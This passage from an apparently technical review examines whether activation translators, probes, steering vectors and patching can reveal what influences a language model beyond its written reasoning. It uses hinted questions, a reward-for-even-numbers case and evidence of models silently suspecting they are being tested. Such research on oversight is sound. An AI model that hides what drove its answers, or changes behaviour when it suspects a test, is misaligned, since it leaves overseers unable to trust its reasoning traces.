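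Oracles have a similar problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activations and then answer the question as any reader of that text would. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, where an untrained translator scored about 5%, and about 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles evidently recovered some facts that weren't in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong.

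The most direct test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did.

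That is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. In the rabbit example, a similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï treats the training of an NLA as a game in which a speaker describes an activation and a listener rebuilds it from the description. An overseer instead has to use the description to choose the true account of the model from several false ones, and training never rewards the NLA for ruling out false accounts.

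To test the overseer's game, Denamganaï used 96 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each account, with one or two details changed. For example, a request to fix a Python function might become one to fix a JavaScript function. A language-model judge then read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account. An easier version of the test used accounts of other conversations as the false options.

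A judge might do well just by noticing which sentences looked edited. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from a different conversation and computed

gain = (score − score with swapped description) / (1 − score with swapped description)

The score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counted as half. For Qwen's NLA, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. The gain of 0.052 is 12% of the 0.437 difference between 0.563 and a perfect score of 1.

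| What the judge read | Gain when the false accounts describe other conversations (%) | Gain when they are edited versions of the true one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95 | Nearly 100 |
| NLA, Qwen | 73 | 12 |
| NLA, Gemma | 77 | 26 |
| Oracle, Gemma, at the NLA's layer | 60 | 19 |
| Oracle, Gemma, at its default layer | 47 | 8 |

The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but helped little with its details. Gemma's NLA did somewhat better than the oracle, though their confidence intervals for edited accounts overlap when compared at the same layer.

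A private code can't explain the poor results, because when Denamganaï used Gemma's reconstructor to compare Qwen's descriptions with the accounts, Gemma's reconstructor separated true from edited accounts about as well as Qwen's own. But some of the details may never have been in that one activation. A general-purpose linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%, so the test doesn't show how much the translator itself lost.

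### Whether the hint changed the answer

An overseer doesn't need a translator for facts already in the transcript. Denamganaï's second experiment concerned whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. It used the hinted questions described earlier, where a linear probe could tell influenced answers from matched controls. The judge had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which the model would have given it anyway.

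The NLAs helped very little. No method of reading their descriptions gained more than 8%, even on the questions where every hint was wrong. Just before the answer, where the probe worked best, no description for either model mentioned a hint. Descriptions of Qwen's activations at the end of the hint did mention its content, but whether or not the hint changed the answer, so a description that mentions a hint doesn't show that the hint affected the answer.

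The oracle did no better. On some comparisons, the judge did slightly worse with the oracle's answers than with answers from an unrelated prompt. However, the oracle was given only the generic request "Describe this text", at a layer it hadn't been trained on. Nobody asked it whether the hint had changed the answer, although its main advantage over an NLA is that it can answer specific questions. The probe had been trained on labelled examples of this distinction. The experiment shows that a generic description can omit useful information, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen question would fail to get it.

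### Two translators, two descriptions

An account of an activation might be more credible if an NLA and an oracle gave it independently. Denamganaï checked how often the two agree by splitting their outputs for Gemma's conversations into short concepts. A language model judged that 71% of the oracle's concepts had no support in the NLA's description, and 84% of the NLA's had none in the oracle's answer. The two outputs still overlapped more than descriptions of different conversations did.

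Both translators could be right, because in the examples Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. But their descriptions overlap so little that one can seldom be used to confirm the other. Even agreement would be limited evidence, because both translators start as copies of the same model and may make the same guesses.

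### The missing test on written reasoning

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal something a model leaves out of its text concerns suspicion of being tested. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions indicated such suspicion in Opus 4.6 on 26% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model hardly ever mentioned this suspicion on those problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measured rate tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, as expected if NLAs detect real suspicion. But an unmentioned suspicion makes a trace unfaithful only if it affected what the model did, and this experiment didn't measure that.

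Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that NLA descriptions improved during training on all their evaluations, including one called CoT Hints. They add that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of them, so the results don't show that an NLA detects anything a text monitor would miss.

Denamganaï's hint experiment involved no written reasoning, so it couldn't test this. Denamganaï suggests repeating it with a chain of thought, which would let researchers compare the translator's description directly with the trace. A fair version would also ask the oracle a specific question and read activations at several points, since the effect of a hint may not be visible at any single point.

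## Steering a model to disclose what influenced it

Some researchers have tried to add missing information to a model's trace by steering the model towards mentioning a hint. A translator instead gives an overseer a separate account of the model's activations to compare with the trace. Steering can also change a model's answer, as in Cox and colleagues' experiments, but here the aim is to make the model disclose more without changing its answer. An ordinary text monitor could then detect the hint's influence by reading the trace.

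Developers could also train models to disclose more. But Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that training which optimises the reasoning, or even only the final output, can teach models to obscure relevant information in their traces. Steering avoids that risk because it doesn't change the weights.

### Building a disclosure vector

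The basic recipe resembles the difference-of-means probe. The researcher runs a model on hinted questions, has a judge sort the traces by whether they mention the hint, and averages each trace's activations at one layer over all the tokens of the response. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups:

v = mean of traces that mention the hint − mean of traces that don't

v̂ = v / |v|

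new x = x + αv̂

The researcher repeats the last step at every token the model generates. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the group averages were (1.3, 2.4) and (1, 2). Then v = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 5, the researcher adds (3, 4) each time. Because v̂ always has length 1, α alone sets the length of the added vector, so researchers can compare vectors from different sources at equal strength.

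The two groups may differ in more than disclosure. For example, if the model mentions the professor mostly on hard questions, v will partly represent difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared this contrastive vector with three others.

A synthetic vector uses written templates instead of the model's own traces. For a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, one template might begin "A Stanford professor suggests 32, so I should consider that", and the other "I will work out the perimeter from the two legs". The model reads both after the same prompts, so the questions are equally difficult in both groups, and the method needs no judge. However, the model might never write such sentences itself.

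The other two vectors come from optimisation. An algorithm starts with a short vector and adjusts it to increase

Σ log P(target token | prompt, earlier target tokens, steering with v)

where the sum runs over the tokens of a text the researcher wants the model to produce. In the specific version, this text mentions the hint in the prompt. In the generic version, it is always the same passage, in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

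### Two ways to count success

In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues built on Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), who studied models trained to reason at length. Occhipinti and colleagues found that linear probes could partly decode faithfulness in the middle and late layers. Steering recovered monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%. Steering vectors made from text the model had not written worked about as well as those made from its own traces. Angdembay and colleagues describe their target as stretches of reasoning that a hint has made unfaithful.

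According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 46% is a share of the traces that were unfaithful before steering, and traces that steering made worse count separately, as side effects. They use a single measure instead:

net change = (converted − regressed) / all traces

A converted trace mentions the hint only with steering, and a regressed trace mentions it only without.

In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 60 mention the hint before steering and 40 don't. Steering makes 18 of the 40 mention it and 3 of the 60 stop mentioning it. The recovery rate is 18/40, or 45%, and the net change is (18 − 3)/100, or +0.15. If steering had made 15 traces stop mentioning the hint instead of 3, the recovery rate would still be 45%, but the net change would be only +0.03.

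The choice of measure greatly affects how the real results compare. With the professor hint on GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes, steering Gemma-3 12B made 22% of all traces start mentioning the hint and 16% stop, a modest net change of +0.06. But 45% of the traces had not mentioned the hint before steering, so the recovery rate was 0.22/0.45, or about 49%. By recovery rate, one of Nguyen and colleagues' weaker results would look better than Occhipinti and colleagues' best one. The regressions would appear only in the side effects, since about 29% of the traces that had mentioned the professor stopped doing so.

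Even after this conversion, the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues kept traces in which the hint had no effect. In many of the traces they counted as "recovered", there was therefore no influence to disclose.

A high recovery rate can also come from chance. Suppose every GPQA trace had a 55% chance of mentioning the professor, and steering only made the model write a new trace with the same chance. About 25% of traces would gain a mention (0.45 × 0.55) and another 25% would lose one. The observed 22% and 16% are not far from that. Occhipinti and colleagues found a low rate of side effects, so chance is unlikely to explain their result.

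### One model out of three

Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They used four hints similar to Young's (the professor, the metadata tag, grading code and unauthorised access), each pointing to a wrong option. They tried all four on GPQA, but only the professor hint on MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each combination had 129 to 165 test questions.

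For Gemma-3 4B, the net change with the professor hint was close to zero on all three datasets. For Qwen, it was close to zero on MMLU and BBH and slightly positive on GPQA, but two of the other hints on GPQA gave small negative changes. These are the results for Gemma-3 12B with the professor hint and the contrastive vector:

| Questions | Converted (%) | Regressed (%) | Net change | 90% margin of error |
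|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29 | 3 | +0.26 | 0.07 |
| BBH | 13 | 3 | +0.10 | 0.05 |
| GPQA | 22 | 16 | +0.06 | 0.09 |

The GPQA result could be chance, although pooling all four hints gives a clearer net change of +0.07, mostly from the unauthorised-access hint (+0.18). The MMLU result is too lopsided for random rewriting to explain.

Steering made looping or incoherent traces 2 to 3 percentage points more common on average. Any disturbance would have caused some of that increase, because the researchers had kept only questions whose unsteered traces were coherent. Steering also lowered Gemma-3 12B's accuracy by 7 points on MMLU, where disclosure rose most. This was the largest drop they report.

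All these figures come from a single judge, GPT-5-nano, which Nguyen and colleagues did not check against human readers or another model. Young (2026) concluded in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that faithfulness, as researchers measure it, is not an objective property of a model, because classifiers disagree about it. Comparing two rates from the same judge reduces this problem, since a lenient judge would raise both. But if steering makes the model refer to the hint more explicitly, the judge may just miss fewer mentions.

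### Almost any vector works where one does

Nguyen and colleagues also applied vectors built for one hint or dataset to the others. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built for a different hint worked about as well on average as one built for the hint being tested, and the same was broadly true of vectors built on a different dataset. In Qwen, vectors built on BBH and MMLU had no effect on those datasets but increased disclosure on GPQA.

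Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with how well steering worked in the test setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well it worked in the setting the vector came from (0.11 and 0.22). The 0.87 and 0.97 are inflated because both effects were calculated from the same test questions and unsteered traces. When the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, these correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. They attribute the rest of the drop to noise in the smaller samples.

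How the vector was built also mattered little. On MMLU, all four methods gave net changes between +0.24 and +0.28 in Gemma-3 12B. But the vectors don't all point the same way. For the professor hint on GPQA, the contrastive and synthetic vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80, while the optimised vectors were almost at right angles to both.

Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign that the vectors capture something general. The results could also mean that almost any push would make this model mention the professor more often on MMLU. The strength of the push made almost no difference there either, with a net change of +0.28 at α = 2.5, +0.26 at α = 5 and +0.28 at α = 7.5. If the vector worked by adding a specific concept, one might expect tripling α to have a larger effect.

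Steering with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. Cox and colleagues used this control in their earlier experiments on steering answers, but the disclosure experiments don't include it. Without it, the transfer results are weak evidence that these models have a general direction for disclosure.

### A good probe doesn't guarantee a good push

Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a trace would mention the hint. On GPQA, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.70 and showed no relationship with the size of the steering effect in any model. For Gemma-3 12B, the grading-code hint had the best probe (0.66) and the smallest steering effect (+0.01).

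The four hints' probe scores are too similar to show much of a relationship with the effect of steering. Comparing the models is more informative. On MMLU, the probes averaged 0.89 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma-3 12B, but with the professor hint, steering had almost no effect in Qwen and its largest effect in Gemma.

The probes are also questionable. They had more weights than training examples, so they separated the training data perfectly in every case. The researchers chose the best layer using the test questions, which inflates the reported scores. They also steered at that layer, which varied across combinations of model, hint and dataset. For the professor hint in Gemma-3 12B, it was layer 10 on MMLU, layer 3 on BBH and layer 15 on GPQA. Some of the difference between datasets may therefore come from steering at different layers. Occhipinti and colleagues found their directions in middle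 and late layers, so these early layers may not have been the best ones to steer.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting failures in multi-step reasoning and correcting them by steering. Across individual cases, the correlation between the probe's output and the effect of steering was −0.002. The same probe was still somewhat useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, with an AUROC of 0.610, better than five other measures of uncertainty.

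### Disclosure, use, or a habit of mentioning hints

A rise in disclosure could come from at least three changes in the model. It might disclose hints it would otherwise have followed silently, which is the goal. It might follow hints more often and mention them when it does. Or it might mention any hint in the prompt, whether or not the hint affects the answer.

To separate these, Nguyen and colleagues count a hint as used if the model gives the hinted answer, and define

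hidden use = used but not mentioned / used

The 100 invented traces show why this is needed. Suppose that half of them give the hinted answer, both before and after steering, and that the net gain of 15 mentions falls entirely in one half or the other:

| | Before steering | Gain among hinted answers | Gain among other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted answer, hint mentioned | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Hinted answer, hint not mentioned | 20 | 5 | 20 |
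| Other answer, hint mentioned | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Other answer, hint not mentioned | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Net change | – | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Hidden use | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The net change is the same in both cases, but only the first gain reduces hidden use.

In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, hidden use fell from 0.31 to 0.05, while use stayed about level (0.32 before steering, 0.35 after). This makes it unlikely that the vector worked mainly by making the model follow the professor more. However, the counts are small, since with 160 test questions, silent traces fell from roughly 16 to 3. On BBH, hidden use fell from 0.33 to 0.23, and on GPQA only from 0.39 to 0.37.

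The fall on MMLU doesn't rule out a habit of mentioning hints, because such a habit would reduce hidden use as well. The published rates allow a check. Before steering, 32 of every 100 traces gave the hinted answer, and about 22 of those mentioned the professor. Since 62 traces mentioned the professor in all, the other 40 mentions came from the 68 traces with a different answer. The same calculation after steering gives the second column:

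| Share of MMLU traces that mention the professor | Before steering (%) | After steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answer | 69 | 95 |
| Other answer | 59 | 86 |

Disclosure rose about as much when the model rejected the hint as when it followed it, which looks more like a general increase in mentioning the professor than a specific tendency to disclose influence. On GPQA, among traces that gave an answer other than the hinted one, the share that mentioned the professor rose from about 43% to 60%, while hidden use of the hint hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on GPQA came mostly from traces that had not used the hint and may reflect "cue mention without reliance".

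A model can honestly mention a hint it rejected. It does this well if it notes the professor's opinion, calculates 30 and explains why the professor must be wrong. But if the model credited the professor with an answer it would have given anyway, it would be replacing an omission with a false statement. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but their measure can't settle it because the judge only checks whether the model shows awareness of the hint, not whether it claims the hint affected its answer.

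Some of the cases they count as use are probably of this kind. They infer use from the fact that 76% to 87% of the models' errors fall on the hinted option, far more than expected by chance. But Gemma-3 12B got 66% of GPQA questions wrong without a hint. If those wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, 22% of all questions would get the hinted answer anyway. With the professor hint, 66% of the traces gave that answer, so about a third of the apparent use might not be due to the hint. On MMLU, where the model makes fewer mistakes, the share would be about a fifth.

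The opposite error is also possible. A steered model might mention that a professor suggests 32 and then reach 32 through a false calculation. The judge would record that the trace acknowledges the hint, even though the trace presents the answer as the result of the calculation. That misrepresents the professor's role almost as badly as not mentioning the professor at all.

A stricter test would use repeated runs to find questions where the hint doesn't affect the answer, then check whether the steered model claims it does. Another useful control would steer the model on prompts without a hint. All of Nguyen and colleagues' steered prompts contained one, so the experiments can't show whether the same steering would make a model cite a professor the prompt doesn't mention.

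## Testing whether the model uses what a probe can decode

Steering a model into mentioning the professor doesn't show that the professor influenced its answer. Probes have the same limitation, because they can find a hint in the activations even if no later layer uses it. The central open question about white-box detectors is whether they detect information the model uses.

### Information that nothing reads

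Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three internal numbers, and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Suppose x is 1 when the prompt contains a hint and 0 when it doesn't, and y = 1 means that the network follows the hint. Probes on h₁ and h₃ both detect the hint with an AUROC of 1.0. But h₁ has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it doesn't change y, while setting h₃ to 0 makes the network ignore the hint. No probe could show that the network uses only h₃, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal.

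Larger models also store information they don't need. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Belinkov traces the problem to the design of probing. Researchers train the probe on activations recorded from a finished model, so the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with the information.

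### Ruling out memorisation by the probe

A more basic question is whether the information comes from the activations at all, since a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define

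selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have memorised most of its answers.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should succeed with any activations as input.

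Control tasks work for words because the same words appear in training and testing. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences, and reasoning traces pose the same difficulty. A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels and retrain the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. Shuffling shows what score a procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the model's activations. It could show, for example, how much choosing the best layer on the test questions, as Nguyen and colleagues did, raises a score.

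Neither control says anything about use. A probe on h₁ would pass both.

### Erasing the information

If a model uses some information, removing it should change what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the probe's direction from every activation:

new x = x − (x·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If x = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), the new x is (0, 4). After this change, the probe's score is the same for every example. They then trained another probe on the new vectors and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

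They tested BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from their context. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings of phrases | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
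| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe could identify the beginnings of phrases well (always guessing the most common label would score 59%), but erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy on a property had almost no correlation with the damage caused by erasing it.

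The last row shows why the random control is necessary. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The row is therefore weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs these relations to predict words. When the researchers supplied the erased relations again and retrained the model's final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

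A lack of effect is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depended on whether they hid the word that BERT had to predict. When they hid it, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5.

The same test could check a linear probe for hints. For the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a researcher would erase the hint's direction and see whether the model's answer changes from 32 back to 30. They would have to erase it at every token from the hint onwards, because attention could still copy the hint from any token left unchanged.

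### Copying activations from another run

Patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run, as Kudo and colleagues did for chains of equations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying activations from a hinted run into an unhinted one tests whether they are sufficient to produce the hinted answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it. If the model stores the hint in two places and either is enough, replacing one of them still leaves the hinted answer, 32, even though the model uses both.

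Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K twice, first asking for steps and then for only the answer. Llama solved 84.6% with steps and 8.7% without. They then replaced the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt with the activation from one token and one layer of the written reasoning, and let the model continue.

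For 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of those that Llama's written reasoning had got wrong, at least one such patch made the model give the right answer. The researchers conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning fails.

But each problem got roughly 2,700 patching attempts, one for each of about 170 reasoning tokens at each of half of Llama's 32 layers. Many successful patches also led the model to write out a new solution. When it wrote one in full, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer.

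In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45 and gave a total of 229 fruits. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200 and reached the correct total of 490. The patch may have transferred only a tendency to write out steps. A model that usually solves such problems when it writes out steps would solve nearly all of them given enough attempts.

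### Comparing with a random vector

A patch might also work just by disturbing the model enough that it no longer follows the instruction to give only the answer. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each patched vector h with another of the same length:

new h = |h| × (αĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the direction of h, and û is a random direction at right angles to it. With α = 1 the vector is unchanged, and with α = 0 its direction is completely random.

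| α | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still give the right answer (%) | 100 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

The content of the activation clearly matters, but about a fifth of the successes didn't depend on it.

Steering experiments also need a random-vector control, which Cox and colleagues used and the disclosure experiments lacked. But this control is fairly weak, since most random directions may have little effect on the model. A stricter control is a vector from an unrelated task, which Esakkiraja and colleagues used for tool calls.

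### Right answers without the written steps

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) extended the patching experiment to 25 tasks, including yes-or-no questions, logic puzzles and film recommendations. On average, patching an activation from the written reasoning into the answer-only prompt gave the correct answer for 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's. The paper calls these activations "recovering" and the rest "failed".

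Linear probes distinguished the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Activations from early in a trace recover the answer more often, so a probe might have succeeded by detecting an activation's position. To test this, the researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea and shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so that only position could predict the labels. Probes trained on these labels scored just 0.55 and 0.53.

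For each question, they then averaged the recovering activations (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and combined them:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point along d, without changing its length. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks, in percent:

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46 | 52 |
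| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Rotated towards the question's own d | 85 | 86 |
| Rotated towards the question's c⁻ | 9 | 16 |
| Rotated towards the average d for the task | 46 | 50 |

The rotated models wrote about 19 tokens per question, while Llama wrote 197 and Qwen wrote 245 when they reasoned in writing. On questions that a model got wrong both with and without written reasoning, the rotated version answered correctly 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

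The researchers used the answer key to sort the activations. On a true-or-false question, this puts activations that lead to "True" in one group and those that lead to "False" in the other, so d may carry the correct answer. The result therefore may not show that the models held correct answers they didn't express.

The results for c⁻ support this suspicion. On Boolean Expressions, a task where guessing would be right about half the time, rotating towards c⁻ reduced Llama's accuracy to 7%. A vector that only lacked the answer should have left accuracy near 50%, unless the model often gave no readable answer, which also counts as wrong. The researchers also trained a model to predict d from the answer-only prompt, but this gave no improvement.

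A useful control would sort the activations by a chosen wrong answer instead. If the resulting direction produced that wrong answer just as reliably, the method would be inserting answers and would provide little evidence about what the model already knew.

Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because a patch is unlikely to produce the right number by chance. On GSM8K, the rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote a few short calculation steps in about 39 tokens, so it seems to have done at least part of the solving after the rotation. The two patching studies show that a model can reach the right answer from an activation in a trace that ends in a wrong one. But that trace may still be faithful, since it may accurately record the mistake that led to the wrong answer.

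The November study also shows why steering along a probe's weights can fail even when the model uses the information. If an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the information and n is noise, the probe w = (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers s exactly. But a change in s affects only the first number, while steering along w also changes the second. The weights of the probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained had a median cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to 0.3 with the direction along which the two groups differ. *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies reasoning on a synthetic task, also warns that a direction that predicts success may not be the best one for steering.

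Conversely, a direction can have a large effect where a probe can decode almost nothing. For Qwen on a causal judgment task, the probe's AUROC was 0.52, but rotation raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

### Influence through the reasoning tokens

Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) asked how much the answer depends on each layer's activations at the reasoning tokens.

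They run the model on a prompt that contains reasoning and on one that doesn't. At one layer, they replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from the second run, and measure how much the log-probability of a given answer falls. They call this the CoT drop. The control drop is the average fall when they do the same to equally many randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. They set either drop to zero if it is negative. The CoT Mediation Index is then

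CMI = max(0, CoT drop − control drop) / (CoT drop + control drop)

If the CoT drop is 0.6 and the control drop is 0.2, the CMI is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The bypass score is 1 − CMI. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the researchers set the CMI to zero when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and never divide by less than 0.001. The CMI still largely ignores the size of an effect. For example, drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, although the answer's probability has fallen by less than 1%.

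They tested 11 models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. These are some of the results, averaged over the questions:

| Model | Mean CMI over all layers | Layers with a CMI above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 0–31 (all) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 21–31, and nine earlier ones |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 0–8, 26, 27 |
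| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 0–2 |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 3–5, 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | None |

In most models, the effect was confined to a few layers, which the researchers call a reasoning window. Its depth varied from the first three layers in DialoGPT-large to mostly late layers in Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Phi-4-mini-reasoning also had a much higher CMI than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but, according to the researchers, was not specifically trained to reason. They suggest that training a model to reason makes it depend more on its written steps. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on one pair of models and 20 questions. The published figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

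The researchers also describe cases in which the output looked fine but the CMI was low. DialoGPT-large had a CMI of zero on five of 20 GSM8K problems, even though the prompts contained worked solutions and correct answers. Its highest score was 0.868. On ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the CMI was almost always zero. The researchers take this as a sign that a model can bypass the written reasoning.

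That conclusion doesn't follow from these experiments, because the models hadn't written the reasoning. For GSM8K it was the dataset's worked solution, and for StrategyQA it was a list of facts and sub-questions supplied with the data. The TruthfulQA prompts contained only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to bypass.

DialoGPT-large, a chatbot model, also didn't seem to have another way to get the GSM8K answers. Without the worked solution, it gave every correct answer a probability below 1%. For one of the five problems with a CMI of zero, the probability was about one in 200 million, so the model apparently couldn't solve that problem at all.

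The patches are also questionable. The two prompts have different lengths, so the same position may hold unrelated words in the two runs, or no word in the shorter one. Many of the control tokens are in the question, which comes first in both prompts, so their activations are the same in both runs. Patching them changes nothing and therefore can't show how sensitive the model is to patching.

Even with better patches, a low CMI at one layer wouldn't prove a bypass, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose attention copies the number 13 from the trace to the final token at layer 10. Patching the trace at layer 20 then has no effect, although the answer depends on the 13. If the model really bypasses the trace, its answer should stay the same even when researchers replace the trace's activations from the first layer on. They would need to run that test on traces the model wrote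 itself and compare the size of the drops as well as their ratio.

### How interventions mislead

The three-number network shows how a successful patch can be misleading. A researcher might patch along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which mixes the idle h₁ with h₂, a number that is always zero in normal use. With a hint, the activations are (1, 0, 1), and without one they are (0, 0, 0). Copying the component along v from the second run into the first gives (½, −½, 1), and the output is

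y = 0 × ½ + 2 × (−½) + 1 × 1 = 0

The network now ignores the hint, although h₃, which actually carries it, is still 1. The patch caused this by using the difference in h₁ to give h₂ a value it never normally has. This makes v appear to carry the hint.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John is giving something to someone, the model has to continue with "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to represent which name came first. Patching along it from a sentence with the names swapped removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't change the layer's output, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%, so most of it depended on the removed part. In a similar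 check on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 141% to 128%.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) calls such routes hidden pathways. It distinguishes harmful changes of this kind from harmless ones that also take activations outside their normal range. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

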